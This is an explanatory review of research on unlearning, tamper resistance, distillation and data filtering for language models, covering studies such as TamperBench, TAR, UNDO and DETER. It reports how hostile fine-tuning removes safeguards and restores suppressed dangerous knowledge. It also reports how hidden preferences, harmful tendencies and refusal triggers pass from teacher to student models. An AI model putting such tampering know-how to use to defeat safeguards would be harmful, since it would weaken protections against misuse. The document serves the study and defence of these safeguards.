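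The benefit seemed to come from avoiding the dominant directions in particular. When the researchers removed the same number of random directions from the loss instead, Llama's cybersecurity score returned to 37.6 per cent, compared with 31.6 for the real method. They also compared versions that had forgotten equally well before the attack, since a model that starts lower may finish lower for that reason alone. Among these, the cybersecurity score returned to 32.6 per cent with the method and 38.9 without it.

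Xiao and colleagues argue that even a much longer attack would fail if the attacker had only related material. Corrections from different examples add up in the dominant directions, which carry what the examples have in common, such as topic and style, but mostly cancel out in the minor directions, which carry what is peculiar to each example. This argument relies on a simplified model of training, and they didn't run a longer attack to check it. The removal also can't stop an attacker who already has the missing facts from teaching them to the model again.

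### Tuning the defence or the attack

None of the three papers reports a re-test by outsiders. For RepSelect, the closest substitute is a test by Xiao and colleagues, who ran their longer attack on Sondej and Yang's earlier technique. Biology scores stayed fairly close to guessing, while cybersecurity scores rose from 20.2 to 37.2 per cent. An independent team has thus found that avoiding the dominant directions helps, but the cybersecurity result suggests that RepSelect's results might also weaken under a longer attack.

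Designers also have the advantage of being able to tune the defence against a known attack. Sondej and colleagues tried 30 settings of each unlearning method to find those that best withstood relearning, but they did not search over the attack's settings. Reporting the best of 30 runs makes any method look better, though RepSelect still led when they compared the median runs. Xiao's team also used the score after relearning to choose how many directions to remove, which can matter a good deal. On biology, the score after the attack was 36.7 per cent with two directions removed and 24.2 per cent with 32 removed.

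A real attacker would work the other way round, starting from the finished model and trying settings until one succeeded.

### TamperBench

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned each attack for each model. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmful replies, fine-tuning on harmless data and disturbing the model's internal activity. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test.

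They needed this condition because tampering can leave a model that complies with requests but is too damaged to be useful. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B that appeared most harmful scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59.

A grading program scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its reply was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer in a smaller trial, where a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 after training on 64 examples.

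The developer's later training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, affected the results inconsistently. Qwen3 assistants were somewhat harder to tamper with than the raw models. Under deliberate attack, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for its raw version. Llama 3 assistants scored higher than the raw models, apparently because they wrote better answers once they had stopped refusing.

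News reports in August 2026 about 21 open-weight models whose safeguards had all failed refer to this study. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes the same 21 models and research partners, so it adds no separate evidence.

The study measured whether models refused, not whether they lacked the knowledge, so a high score after tampering shows that suppression has failed. It doesn't show how a model would fare if its developer had tried to unlearn the knowledge itself, a limitation Hossain and colleagues list.

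Extra protection against tampering didn't help much either. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened and released, one of them with circuit breaking. In general, they became about as harmful under attack as the unprotected model. (Three members of the TamperBench team had helped to design two of the five defences, so the tests of those two weren't fully independent.)

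The team then applied seven published defences themselves, each to three models, using the designers' recommended settings. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven changed the average score under deliberate attack by no more than 0.04. Two others seriously damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 per cent to between 7 and 9 per cent, and attacks still brought average harmfulness to 0.70 or more. The seventh defence was tamper-resistant training.

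Some defences did work against a smaller attack, which was limited to 64 steps and used data with only 2 per cent harmful examples. The researchers tuned two defences against this attack. One of them, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only to 0.41. Under the full version of the attack, every model with either defence scored at least 0.82.

This result is more useful to a company that sells fine-tuning than to one that publishes its weights, because the seller can limit the number of training steps and screen out most harmful examples, which keeps any attack by a customer close to the smaller one.

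### From thousands of steps to several hundred

Papers on tamper resistance often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier review, note that the best result under outside testing is only several hundred. (That review and *Deep Ignorance*, which gave a similar figure, have authors in common, so the two aren't independent.)

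The claim made for tamper-resistant training (TAR) has shrunk since the method was introduced in 2024. TAR repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. Its designers originally said it could resist thousands of fine-tuning steps.

The TamperBench team tested the weights released by TAR's designers. The highest harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than for the unprotected Llama model, the clearest improvement among the five hardened models. But the TAR model was much less capable even before any attack, scoring about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro compared with about 45 per cent for the original. Eight points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since specific and convincing replies score higher for harmfulness, part of TAR's apparent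 protection may be due to the model's lower competence.

The team then made its own TAR versions of three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered the average score under deliberate attack from 0.85 to 0.79. It had no effect on the other two.

TAR's designers had assumed a weaker attacker, and TAR did better against the 64-step attack. After tuning, a version of it reduced the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Slowing a small attack has some value, but it falls far short of withstanding thousands of steps by an attacker who is free to choose the settings.

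### Losing a safeguard by accident

A safeguard can also fail when nobody is attacking it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but the protection faded when they fine-tuned the model on harmless text. Other researchers have largely reversed RMU with very little data, none of it about the unlearned subject.

A likely reason is that the forget loss no longer applies after unlearning, so nothing holds the edited weights in place. Standard methods make much of their change in the dominant directions, which the model also uses heavily to process ordinary text. Further training on almost any text will therefore move the weights along those directions, and some of that movement may undo the edit.

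Hossain and colleagues saw a milder form of this with refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data made many models more harmful with little loss of ability. After such training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a version hardened with an extension of circuit breaking. The hardening therefore gave some protection against accidental damage, but it gave almost none against deliberate attack, under which both versions averaged 0.85.

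Such accidents are easy to miss. A company might download a protected model, train it on customer emails and test whether it answers customers well. The company would have no obvious reason to check whether the model had also regained some knowledge of dangerous biology.

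## Can two models behave alike while only one still holds the capability?

Two models can produce almost identical outputs while only one still holds a capability. Similarly, an early i486SX with its FPU switched off and a later one made without an FPU ran ordinary software in the same way. Lee and colleagues built such a pair of neural networks, then trained both further to see which would regain the capability first. They also tested whether they could copy a suppressed model's behaviour into new weights without also copying the capability.

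### Matching the oracle

The experiment uses distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. At each position in a text, both models give a probability for every possible next token. The student's loss is

sum over all tokens of P(teacher) × log[ P(teacher) / P(student) ]

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

Lee and colleagues distilled the English-only oracle model from the Korean example into two students of the same design and size. One started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both trained on equal parts English and Korean text, so they learned to copy the oracle's bad predictions on Korean as well as its good ones on English.

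A second version used arithmetic and models with 300 million weights. The original model had learned all four operations from equations and word problems, while the oracle had learned only addition and subtraction. In both versions, the loss fell close to zero for both students, meaning their outputs nearly matched the oracle's.

Lee and colleagues then trained the oracle and the two students for 500 steps on the forgotten material. For Korean, this came to about eight million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training. At each point, they report the result from the best of ten learning rates.

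The student that had started as the bilingual model regained its Korean much sooner than the other two models. The student that had started from random weights relearned at about the same pace as the oracle. The arithmetic models followed the same pattern, and the gap appeared at every learning rate. (The results are curves without exact figures, so they don't give a restoration ratio.)

The slower student processed as much Korean text in training as the bilingual model. But it learned little of the language because its target was always the oracle's prediction of the next token rather than the actual next token.

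### Why equal outputs can hide unequal weights

A model with only two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is g × w, where w stands for a stored skill and g for the connection that lets the skill show. Relearning aims for an output of 1, and each training step changes the weights by

change in g = η × (1 − gw) × w
change in w = η × (1 − gw) × g

where η is the learning rate, here 0.1.

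| Model | g | w | Output before | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Never learned | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00001 |

Both models start with an output of zero, but after one step the suppressed model's output is 10,000 times as large as the other's. More training towards an output of zero wouldn't reduce w, because the output is already correct once g is zero.

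Lee, the first author, gives a similar account of the real models in a later personal post, *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. In this account, further training reconnects structure that unlearning left in place because that is the easiest way to lower the loss. Lee admits to having no formal argument that this must happen.

Other studies suggest that a model's outputs don't reliably show what remains in its weights. *RULER* (2026) tested a method called Bad Teacher, which trains a model to match a randomly initialised one on the data it should forget. The resulting models passed tests of their outputs, but their internal activity still showed statistically significant traces of the data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that the same unlearning procedure gave increasingly different results on models that had followed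 different training paths before unlearning.

### Copying a suppressed model into fresh weights

A developer who wants to remove a capability doesn't usually have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues copied a model that had been through ordinary unlearning instead. They first suppressed the capability with gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU. Then they distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialised one of the same size, using the original training text. They called this procedure unlearn-and-distill.

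The maximum entropy teacher was a good substitute for an oracle. Its loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that gave all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 12.45 (using natural logarithms), so the teacher's predictions for Korean were almost uninformative.

With all three methods, the distilled student relearned more slowly than the suppressed model it had copied. Some students relearned nearly as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic, where the initial unlearning had also been least successful.

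Lee and colleagues also needed to label only about 0.01 per cent of the training data for the unlearning step, and they left the rest unlabelled for distillation. Filtering, by contrast, requires a person or program to judge every document before training.

### When the teacher gives the answer away

A student model can pick up a capability that its teacher never openly shows. In a post about the paper, Lee and colleagues describe trying to remove the ability to tell stories involving trees from a small model trained on children's stories. They suppressed the ability and distilled the model into a new student, but the student still relearned it easily. They think filtering the data would have prevented this.

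Their explanation is that a teacher's probabilities contain more information than the text. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that a company has a data centre in one town, and removes every sentence that mentions that data centre. A harmless sentence about the company's data centre in a second town may remain. A teacher that knows about both will give a high probability to each town's name at the point where the sentence names the town, and the student will learn both locations.

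Fabien, a commenter who also works on unlearning, questioned whether unlearn-and-distill differs much from filtering. RMU mainly scrambles a model's output on text that looks harmful, so Fabien argued that a developer could get a similar effect by training a classifier on a few labelled examples and skipping whatever it flags. Lee and colleagues replied that small differences in the teacher's predictions on harmless text probably matter too, but they hadn't tested this. Fabien held the opposite view with only about 60 per cent confidence.

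If Fabien is right, the saving in labels is less impressive, because a classifier also needs few labels. Lee's other argument for unlearning, which doesn't depend on the number of labels, is that a developer can observe a harmful ability in a finished model and suppress it, whereas filtering requires guessing which documents will produce it.

### UNDO

Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly. They call this Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, or UNDO. After ordinary unlearning, it replaces every weight with

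new weight = (1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

θ is the weight in the suppressed model, and N is a random number like those normally used to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight is lost, and β sets the size of the noise. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the network is completely random.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 give

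0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212

The weight has shrunk by more than half, and very little of what is left is noise. Lee and colleagues found that β mattered much less than α, and that just shrinking the weights could also work.

The damaged model performs badly at everything. It is then trained to imitate the undamaged suppressed model. Training stops when it recovers at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the training data. This is meant to restore English without restoring Korean, because the model it imitates no longer shows any Korean.

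Lee and colleagues measured durability on a scale from the suppressed model to the filtered one:

robustness = (UNDO score − suppressed score) ÷ (filtered score − suppressed score)

All three scores are for the forgotten material after relearning. Suppose that 500 steps of relearning bring the suppressed model to 90 per cent on multiplication and division, the filtered model to 50 and the UNDO model to 70. The robustness is (70 − 90) ÷ (50 − 90), or 0.5. (The figure of 50 is realistic, since Lee reports that even the oracle reached about that level on arithmetic. The others are invented.)

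More damage made the removal more durable but took longer to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, and even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. For arithmetic, the benefit was worthwhile only when α was at least 0.55. Lee and colleagues report that, at the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

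UNDO also resisted relearning better than three other methods, including RepNoise and the smoothing that Fan and colleagues used. Those methods often appeared effective before relearning but deteriorated sharply by 500 steps.

### What the savings leave out

The figure of 60 to 80 per cent is based on the number of training steps, but in distillation the teacher also has to process the text to supply its predictions. As a rule of thumb, making predictions takes about a third as much arithmetic as a full training step. A teacher the same size as the student would therefore add about a third to the computation, bringing the total to about 80 to 107 per cent of that needed for retraining. On that estimate, UNDO at its strongest setting saves little or no computing.

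Weaker settings need less computing, but reaching a robustness of 0.5 still took about 30 per cent of the computing needed to train from scratch. Fabien called this "brutally expensive" compared with the 1 per cent one might have hoped for. Lee and colleagues expect AI companies to have faster methods of distillation, and Fabien accepted that a partial run using little computing could be a useful trial before a full one.

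The extra computation is easier to justify for a company that already plans to distil its model. Companies often do this to get a smaller model that takes less computation to run, and unlearning first adds comparatively little work. But a new student model needs a lot of general text. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trained a randomly initialised model only on data for the abilities it was meant to keep, and the model failed to learn basic language, scoring nearly zero.

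### Dangerous knowledge in a two-billion-weight model

The most realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about two billion weights, and the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. Lee and colleagues suppressed the knowledge with RMU or maximum entropy, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0. They attacked the resulting models with seven combinations of data, text length and prior damage to the weights, each at several learning rates.

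UNDO made both kinds of unlearning more resistant to relearning in both subjects. But it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88 points on average, and other methods balanced durability and general knowledge about as well, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had shown on Korean and arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient repair. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on two trillion tokens, but they were able to distil on only 300 million, or 0.015 per cent of that number. With so little repair, the model could not recover from stronger damage, which is set by α. The original model scored 55 per cent on MMLU, while repaired versions scored 49 per cent with α = 0.25, 37 per cent with α = 0.35 and 25 per cent, no better than guessing, with α = 0.6.

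In the Korean experiment, repairing a model after damage of α = 0.6 took about 35 per cent as much text as the original training. If the same share applied to Gemma, the repair would need 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what the experiment used. A large company could afford that, but the experiment doesn't show that the result would be as durable as it was for Korean. Lee points out in the later post that a larger model trained for longer might also need more damage.

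### Do hidden traits pass to a fresh student?

Lee's post also links these results to subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for one animal and had it generate lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists acquired the preference, but only if it had started from the same weights as the teacher. Lee took this as further evidence that a freshly initialized student doesn't inherit capabilities hidden in its teacher.

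More recent experiments contradict that explanation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences also passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. With number lists, the effect was usually much weaker between different models. In the Pythia family of small open-weight models, 97 per cent of students that shared their teacher's base model favoured the animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point.

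Distillation on probabilities, the kind Lee and colleagues used, depended less on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Tang and colleagues had the students write the text while the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, even though the researchers had screened the text for animal words. Students with the same base model as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

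However, words related to the chosen animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as they did in the untrained version. When the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, the effect fell sharply, and it almost vanished when the teacher was a small Pythia model and the student a larger one. The preference was therefore hidden from anyone reading the text but partly visible in the probabilities, which the student copies.

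This is compatible with the Korean result, because the maximum entropy teacher's probabilities on Korean text contained almost no information about the language, so its student had little to copy. It still means a developer can't rely on fresh weights alone, and should check the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text as well as its answers to dangerous questions.

Researchers still dispute whether subliminal learning is common in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect appears only with LoRA, a technique that uses less compute by training a small add-on, and disappears when training changes all of the student's weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million of them. Both studies concern mild preferences, which take far less information to convey than a working knowledge of virology.

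Students can pick up other traits from their teachers too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that students acquired harmful tendencies even when the teacher only scored text the students had written. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers passed on knowledge of test questions through text on other subjects. A hidden trigger that made the teacher refuse requests transferred only weakly through the teacher's writing but much more strongly through its probabilities. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) found that students learned about subjects missing from the distillation data, but often lost this knowledge when they later learned from another teacher.

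None of these teacher models had been through unlearning, so the studies don't measure how often unlearn-and-distill fails. But they make the failure with stories about trees seem less unusual.

### Could anything cheaper work?

In the post, Lee doubts that a capability can be removed after training with little compute, because removal would mean rebuilding much of the network. Lee thinks that enough damage to the network is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the capability is gone.

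The unlearning method RepSelect resisted relearning on dangerous biology without large-scale rebuilding, which is evidence against the strongest form of this claim. Sondej and colleagues report that MMLU scores stayed within one or two points of the original. In their test on harmful replies about animals, ten forget-set examples gave more than half of the full benefit. But the attacks on RepSelect used far less text than Lee's Korean test, so the two results may not conflict.

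Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, also use damage and repair, but to estimate an oracle's predictions without training an oracle. Their method, SHIFT, makes a temporary copy of the model, moves its weights part of the way back toward their values before fine-tuning, and then trains the copy briefly on the retain set. Knowledge that the retain set supports should recover, while knowledge that came only from the forget set should stay weaker.

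The method estimates the oracle's predictions by extrapolating from the difference between the copy's predictions and the current model's. If moving the weights halfway back lowers the log-probability of a forgotten token by 1, the method estimates a drop of 2 for the oracle. It then trains the current model to match these estimates on the forget set and repeats the process from the updated weights. In a simplified linear model of training, this process leads exactly to the oracle.

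In a real Llama model with one billion weights, the first estimate captured about 80 per cent of the true gap. On TOFU, SHIFT came on average 3.7 times closer to the oracle than the best of eleven other methods. Luong and Chen report that it stayed close to the oracle under relearning attacks.

That result is better than oracle matching would suggest, since SHIFT also trains existing weights to produce an oracle's outputs. This is probably because TOFU's facts were added by fine-tuning and are easy to remove. SHIFT also needs a copy of the weights from before the model learned the unwanted material. If the model learned that material early in its original training, the copy would be little better than a random network.

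## Is a capability that was never learned harder to install?

Intel's last i486SX chips had no FPU because Intel had left it out of the design. The closest equivalent for a model is data filtering, which removes the documents that teach a capability from the training data before training begins. A capability that a model never learned is usually harder to install than a suppressed one is to restore, but installing it can still take no more text than a novel contains.

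The comparison with hardware is imperfect because anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, while nobody can add a circuit to a finished die.

### Filtering dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text. Half of the last 50 billion came from scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer material, which gave the model trained on unfiltered data enough opportunity to learn some biology.

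Their filter had two stages. In the first, a language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 papers on dangerous biology, and the researchers kept the 6,178 terms that were characteristic of such papers. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About nine in ten documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on labelled examples removed the remaining documents that it rated as risky.

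The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the general web text and 9.36 per cent of those in the final 50 billion tokens. The weak version filtered the web text the same way but used the classifier on the final 50 billion tokens, where it removed 4.96 per cent of documents. The filtered models trained on some text twice so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

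The table gives each model's percentage scores before any relearning. The first two columns show scores on the two cleaned-up sets of WMDP-Bio questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

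When the models judged each answer separately, the filtered ones did little better than guessing. On multiple choice, they scored about half as far above chance as the unfiltered model. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by the same two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

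The experiment concerns a modest amount of knowledge, because even the unfiltered model didn't know much dangerous biology. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 65 per cent on the same multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached about 50 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio test, and spent the rest of their budget on comparing filters.

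### Relearning for 10,000 steps

O'Brien and colleagues tested durability by attacking the models with further training on 24,453 papers about dangerous biology, including the sources of the test questions. They made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, compared with about five days on 128 processors to train one of the models from scratch.

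The researchers report that the filtered models resisted relearning throughout, and did so for more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. The scores are plotted as curves without final figures, so the gap that remained after 10,000 steps is hard to state exactly. Even before relearning, the filtered models scored only 8 to 12 points below the unfiltered one.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on text that the filter had removed, using the 80,000 documents that their classifier rated most dangerous. These taught the models less than the same number of tokens from the scientific papers. Training on harmless encyclopedia text restored none of the filtered knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

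One attempt to strengthen the filter failed. The researchers used a language model to rewrite the papers with incorrect biology, then added the false versions to the final stage of training. They expected false beliefs to hinder relearning. The models did learn slightly more slowly by the multiple-choice measure, but the false papers often raised their initial scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helps a model guess, even if the text is false.

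Needing 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is probably not a high barrier, since anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run many more. Good data may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce and contain only relatively harmless material. Truly dangerous data might require rarer expertise, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

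### Filtering single tokens

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Only about 23 per cent of the documents in their training data, a collection of educational web pages, contained no medical tokens, so removing every document with any medical content would leave little to train on. Only about half of the tokens in the documents their classifier labelled medical were themselves medical.

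Because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security depending on context, they trained a classifier to label each token using the words on both sides of it. They used the labels in two ways. Under masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the original.

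Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do as badly on medical text as a filtered one. At the largest size, it would need about a 30th of the computing used for the document-filtered model and less than a 7,000th of that used for the token-removal model. The second figure is probably an extrapolation, because an unfiltered model trained with so little computing would be smaller than any in the series. Computing grows roughly with the square of model size in a series like this one, so the smallest model used about a 900th as much as the largest.

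The models also showed little medical knowledge in other tests. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. A model trained with masking, when asked how adults get botulism, attributed it to "bullying, peer pressure, and social media".

The effects on relearning are smaller. To match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, the largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU. With masking, the figure was 3 times, and with removal it was 13 times.

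The restoration ratio depends heavily on the choice of oracle. With the document-filtered model as the oracle, RMU has a ratio of 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, which looks fairly close to removal. With the token-removal model, its ratio is 1 ÷ 13, or 0.08, which looks like suppression. The second comparison is probably fairer, because document filtering leaves scattered medical text in the training data.

Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40 per cent of training unfiltered, masking became about ten times less effective.

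### Training against a subject

A filtered model never practises medicine, but nothing in its training discourages it from learning medicine later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi added such a discouragement. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the training tokens, and kept the most strongly medical quarter of what they had removed as negative examples. The model trained normally on everything else. After every 50 ordinary steps, it took one step in the opposite direction on the negative examples. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

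ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss on kept text)
suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

where θ stands for the weights, η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. They used c = 5 for the smaller models and c = 3 for the largest.

The suppression step is gradient ascent, which made finished models produce gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Here it did limited damage outside medicine, probably because 50 ordinary training steps followed each suppression step and repaired general ability. Glarou and Jaggi tried six other forget losses, including maximum entropy, on a small model, and none gave a better balance between durability and general ability. The extra steps add about 2 per cent to the compute used for training.

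The table shows how many million tokens from PubMed, a database of medical research, each model needed to match the loss of a model trained on everything.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token removal | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
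| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest. This is encouraging because many safeguards get weaker as models grow. But the larger models had also trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per weight, and DETER's budget fell from about 0.017 per cent of pretraining to 0.010 per cent.

The smallest budgets are also measured coarsely. Each relearning step used about 41,000 tokens, so the largest filtered model caught up after two or three steps, while DETER lasted about 51. One step more or less for the filtered model would change the ratio considerably.

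### Strong suppression that vanished

Some versions of DETER seemed far stronger than others until relearning began. The difference came from the optimiser, which uses running averages of past corrections to decide the next change to the weights. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps, but they also tried using a single set for both.

In a model with 224 million weights, shared averages raised the loss on PubMed papers by 25.2 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 8.1 for separate averages. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of relearning. The shared version then caught up after 2.5 times as many tokens as plain filtering, compared with 3.4 times for the separate version, so testing only the finished model would have favored the version that was quicker to relearn. Sharing the averages also did far more damage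 to biology, the subject closest to medicine.

RMU was similarly misleading at the largest size. Before relearning, it had raised the loss on medical questions by 4.69, slightly more than DETER's 4.09, but undoing it took about a fourteenth as many tokens as undoing DETER.

Glarou and Jaggi don't know why DETER lasts longer. The model may contain less medical knowledge, or its knowledge may be organised in a way that makes medicine slower to learn. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

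### Why the recovery budgets differ so much

Filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in the medical study, but in the biology study it was still slowing relearning after 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many.

| | Medicine | Dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 1.03 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | About 20.6 billion | 550 billion |
| Relearning tokens | 0.10 million, when the model caught up | 305 million, when the test stopped |
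| Share of pretraining | About 0.0005% | About 0.055% |
| Sign of recovery | Loss on medical papers | Correct answers to questions |
| Tester's settings | The fastest of many, chosen for each model | One learning rate for all models |

The budgets still differ by a factor of more than 100 when expressed as shares of pretraining. It also isn't clear that longer pretraining makes a filtered model harder to teach. In Glarou and Jaggi's series, the budget for undoing document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, while pretraining length grew about ninefold. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining to catch up. Neither result suggests that model size or pretraining length explains why the biology filter lasted longer.

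A more likely explanation is that the researchers measured recovery by the model's loss on PubMed papers. Document filtering had raised the billion-weight model's loss on those papers by only 0.21, so it had little to recover. Two or three training steps could teach the model that medical papers have abstracts, report sample sizes and use certain phrases, but they could not teach it much medicine.

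Glarou and Jaggi checked this by testing three of their smaller models on medical questions when each counted as recovered. Before relearning, the 521-million-weight filtered model's loss on the correct answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. Once its loss on medical papers had fully caught up, the gap on questions was 1.54, so it had learned none of the missing answers. Because loss is measured in natural logarithms, that gap means the filtered model gave each token of a correct answer, on average, about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it.

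The same check makes DETER's advantage look smaller. When the 521-million-weight DETER model caught up on papers, after 1.58 million tokens, its gap on medical questions was still 2.32. The token-removal model had almost the same gap, 2.34, after 0.18 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi then continued the attack on their two largest model sizes until it reached 0.08 per cent of pretraining, or 16 million tokens for the billion-weight models. At that point, DETER still did worse on medical questions than document filtering, as intended, but no worse than token removal.

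O'Brien and colleagues measured answers from the start, so their test measures knowledge more directly. The breadth of the subject probably matters too. Medicine overlaps with so much ordinary writing that filtered training data still contains much of its vocabulary, and almost any medical paper helps a model predict the next one. WMDP-Bio questions cover particular findings, many of which appear in only a few papers, so a model has to learn them more or less one at a time.

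The attacks also differed in strength. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the settings that worked fastest against each model, while O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate throughout. Chen and colleagues' results with different learning rates suggest that a better-tuned attack might have restored the capability in the filtered biology models sooner. O'Brien and colleagues' attack was still strong enough to undo circuit breaking.

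The researchers stopped at 305 million, so they didn't measure the amount needed to install the missing knowledge, which might be somewhat or very much higher. If they had measured the loss on biology papers instead, their filtered models might well have caught up within a tiny fraction of 305 million.

The studies are therefore compatible. A filtered model picks up the language of a missing subject almost at once, but learns its facts much more slowly. The speed of learning facts matters more to someone worried about dangerous knowledge, though learning either takes little training compared with pretraining.

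### What filtering costs

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that even running both stages of the filter on all of the data would add less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. Filtering has larger drawbacks: the filter makes mistakes, and someone has to decide in advance what to remove.

On a labelled set of scientific papers and web pages, their list of terms caught 98 per cent of the documents about dangerous biology, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were about dangerous biology. A random sample of the list includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and a page with two such terms would have been removed even if it was harmless. Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter performed similarly, catching 99 per cent of medical documents, but only 45 per cent of the documents it removed were medical.

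Both teams deliberately accepted many false alarms, because misses can do a lot of harm. If Glarou and Jaggi had chosen the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, 15 per cent of the medical documents would have stayed in the training data. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors by flipping some of their labels at random. When the labels were good to begin with, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A more aggressive threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but the model loses some ability in every subject.

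When DETER wrongly flags a useful document, the model loses that document. If the document ends up among the negative examples, training also pushes the model away from what it contains. Glarou and Jaggi limited this risk by choosing negative examples cautiously. In a test, 94 per cent of the documents above their threshold were medical.

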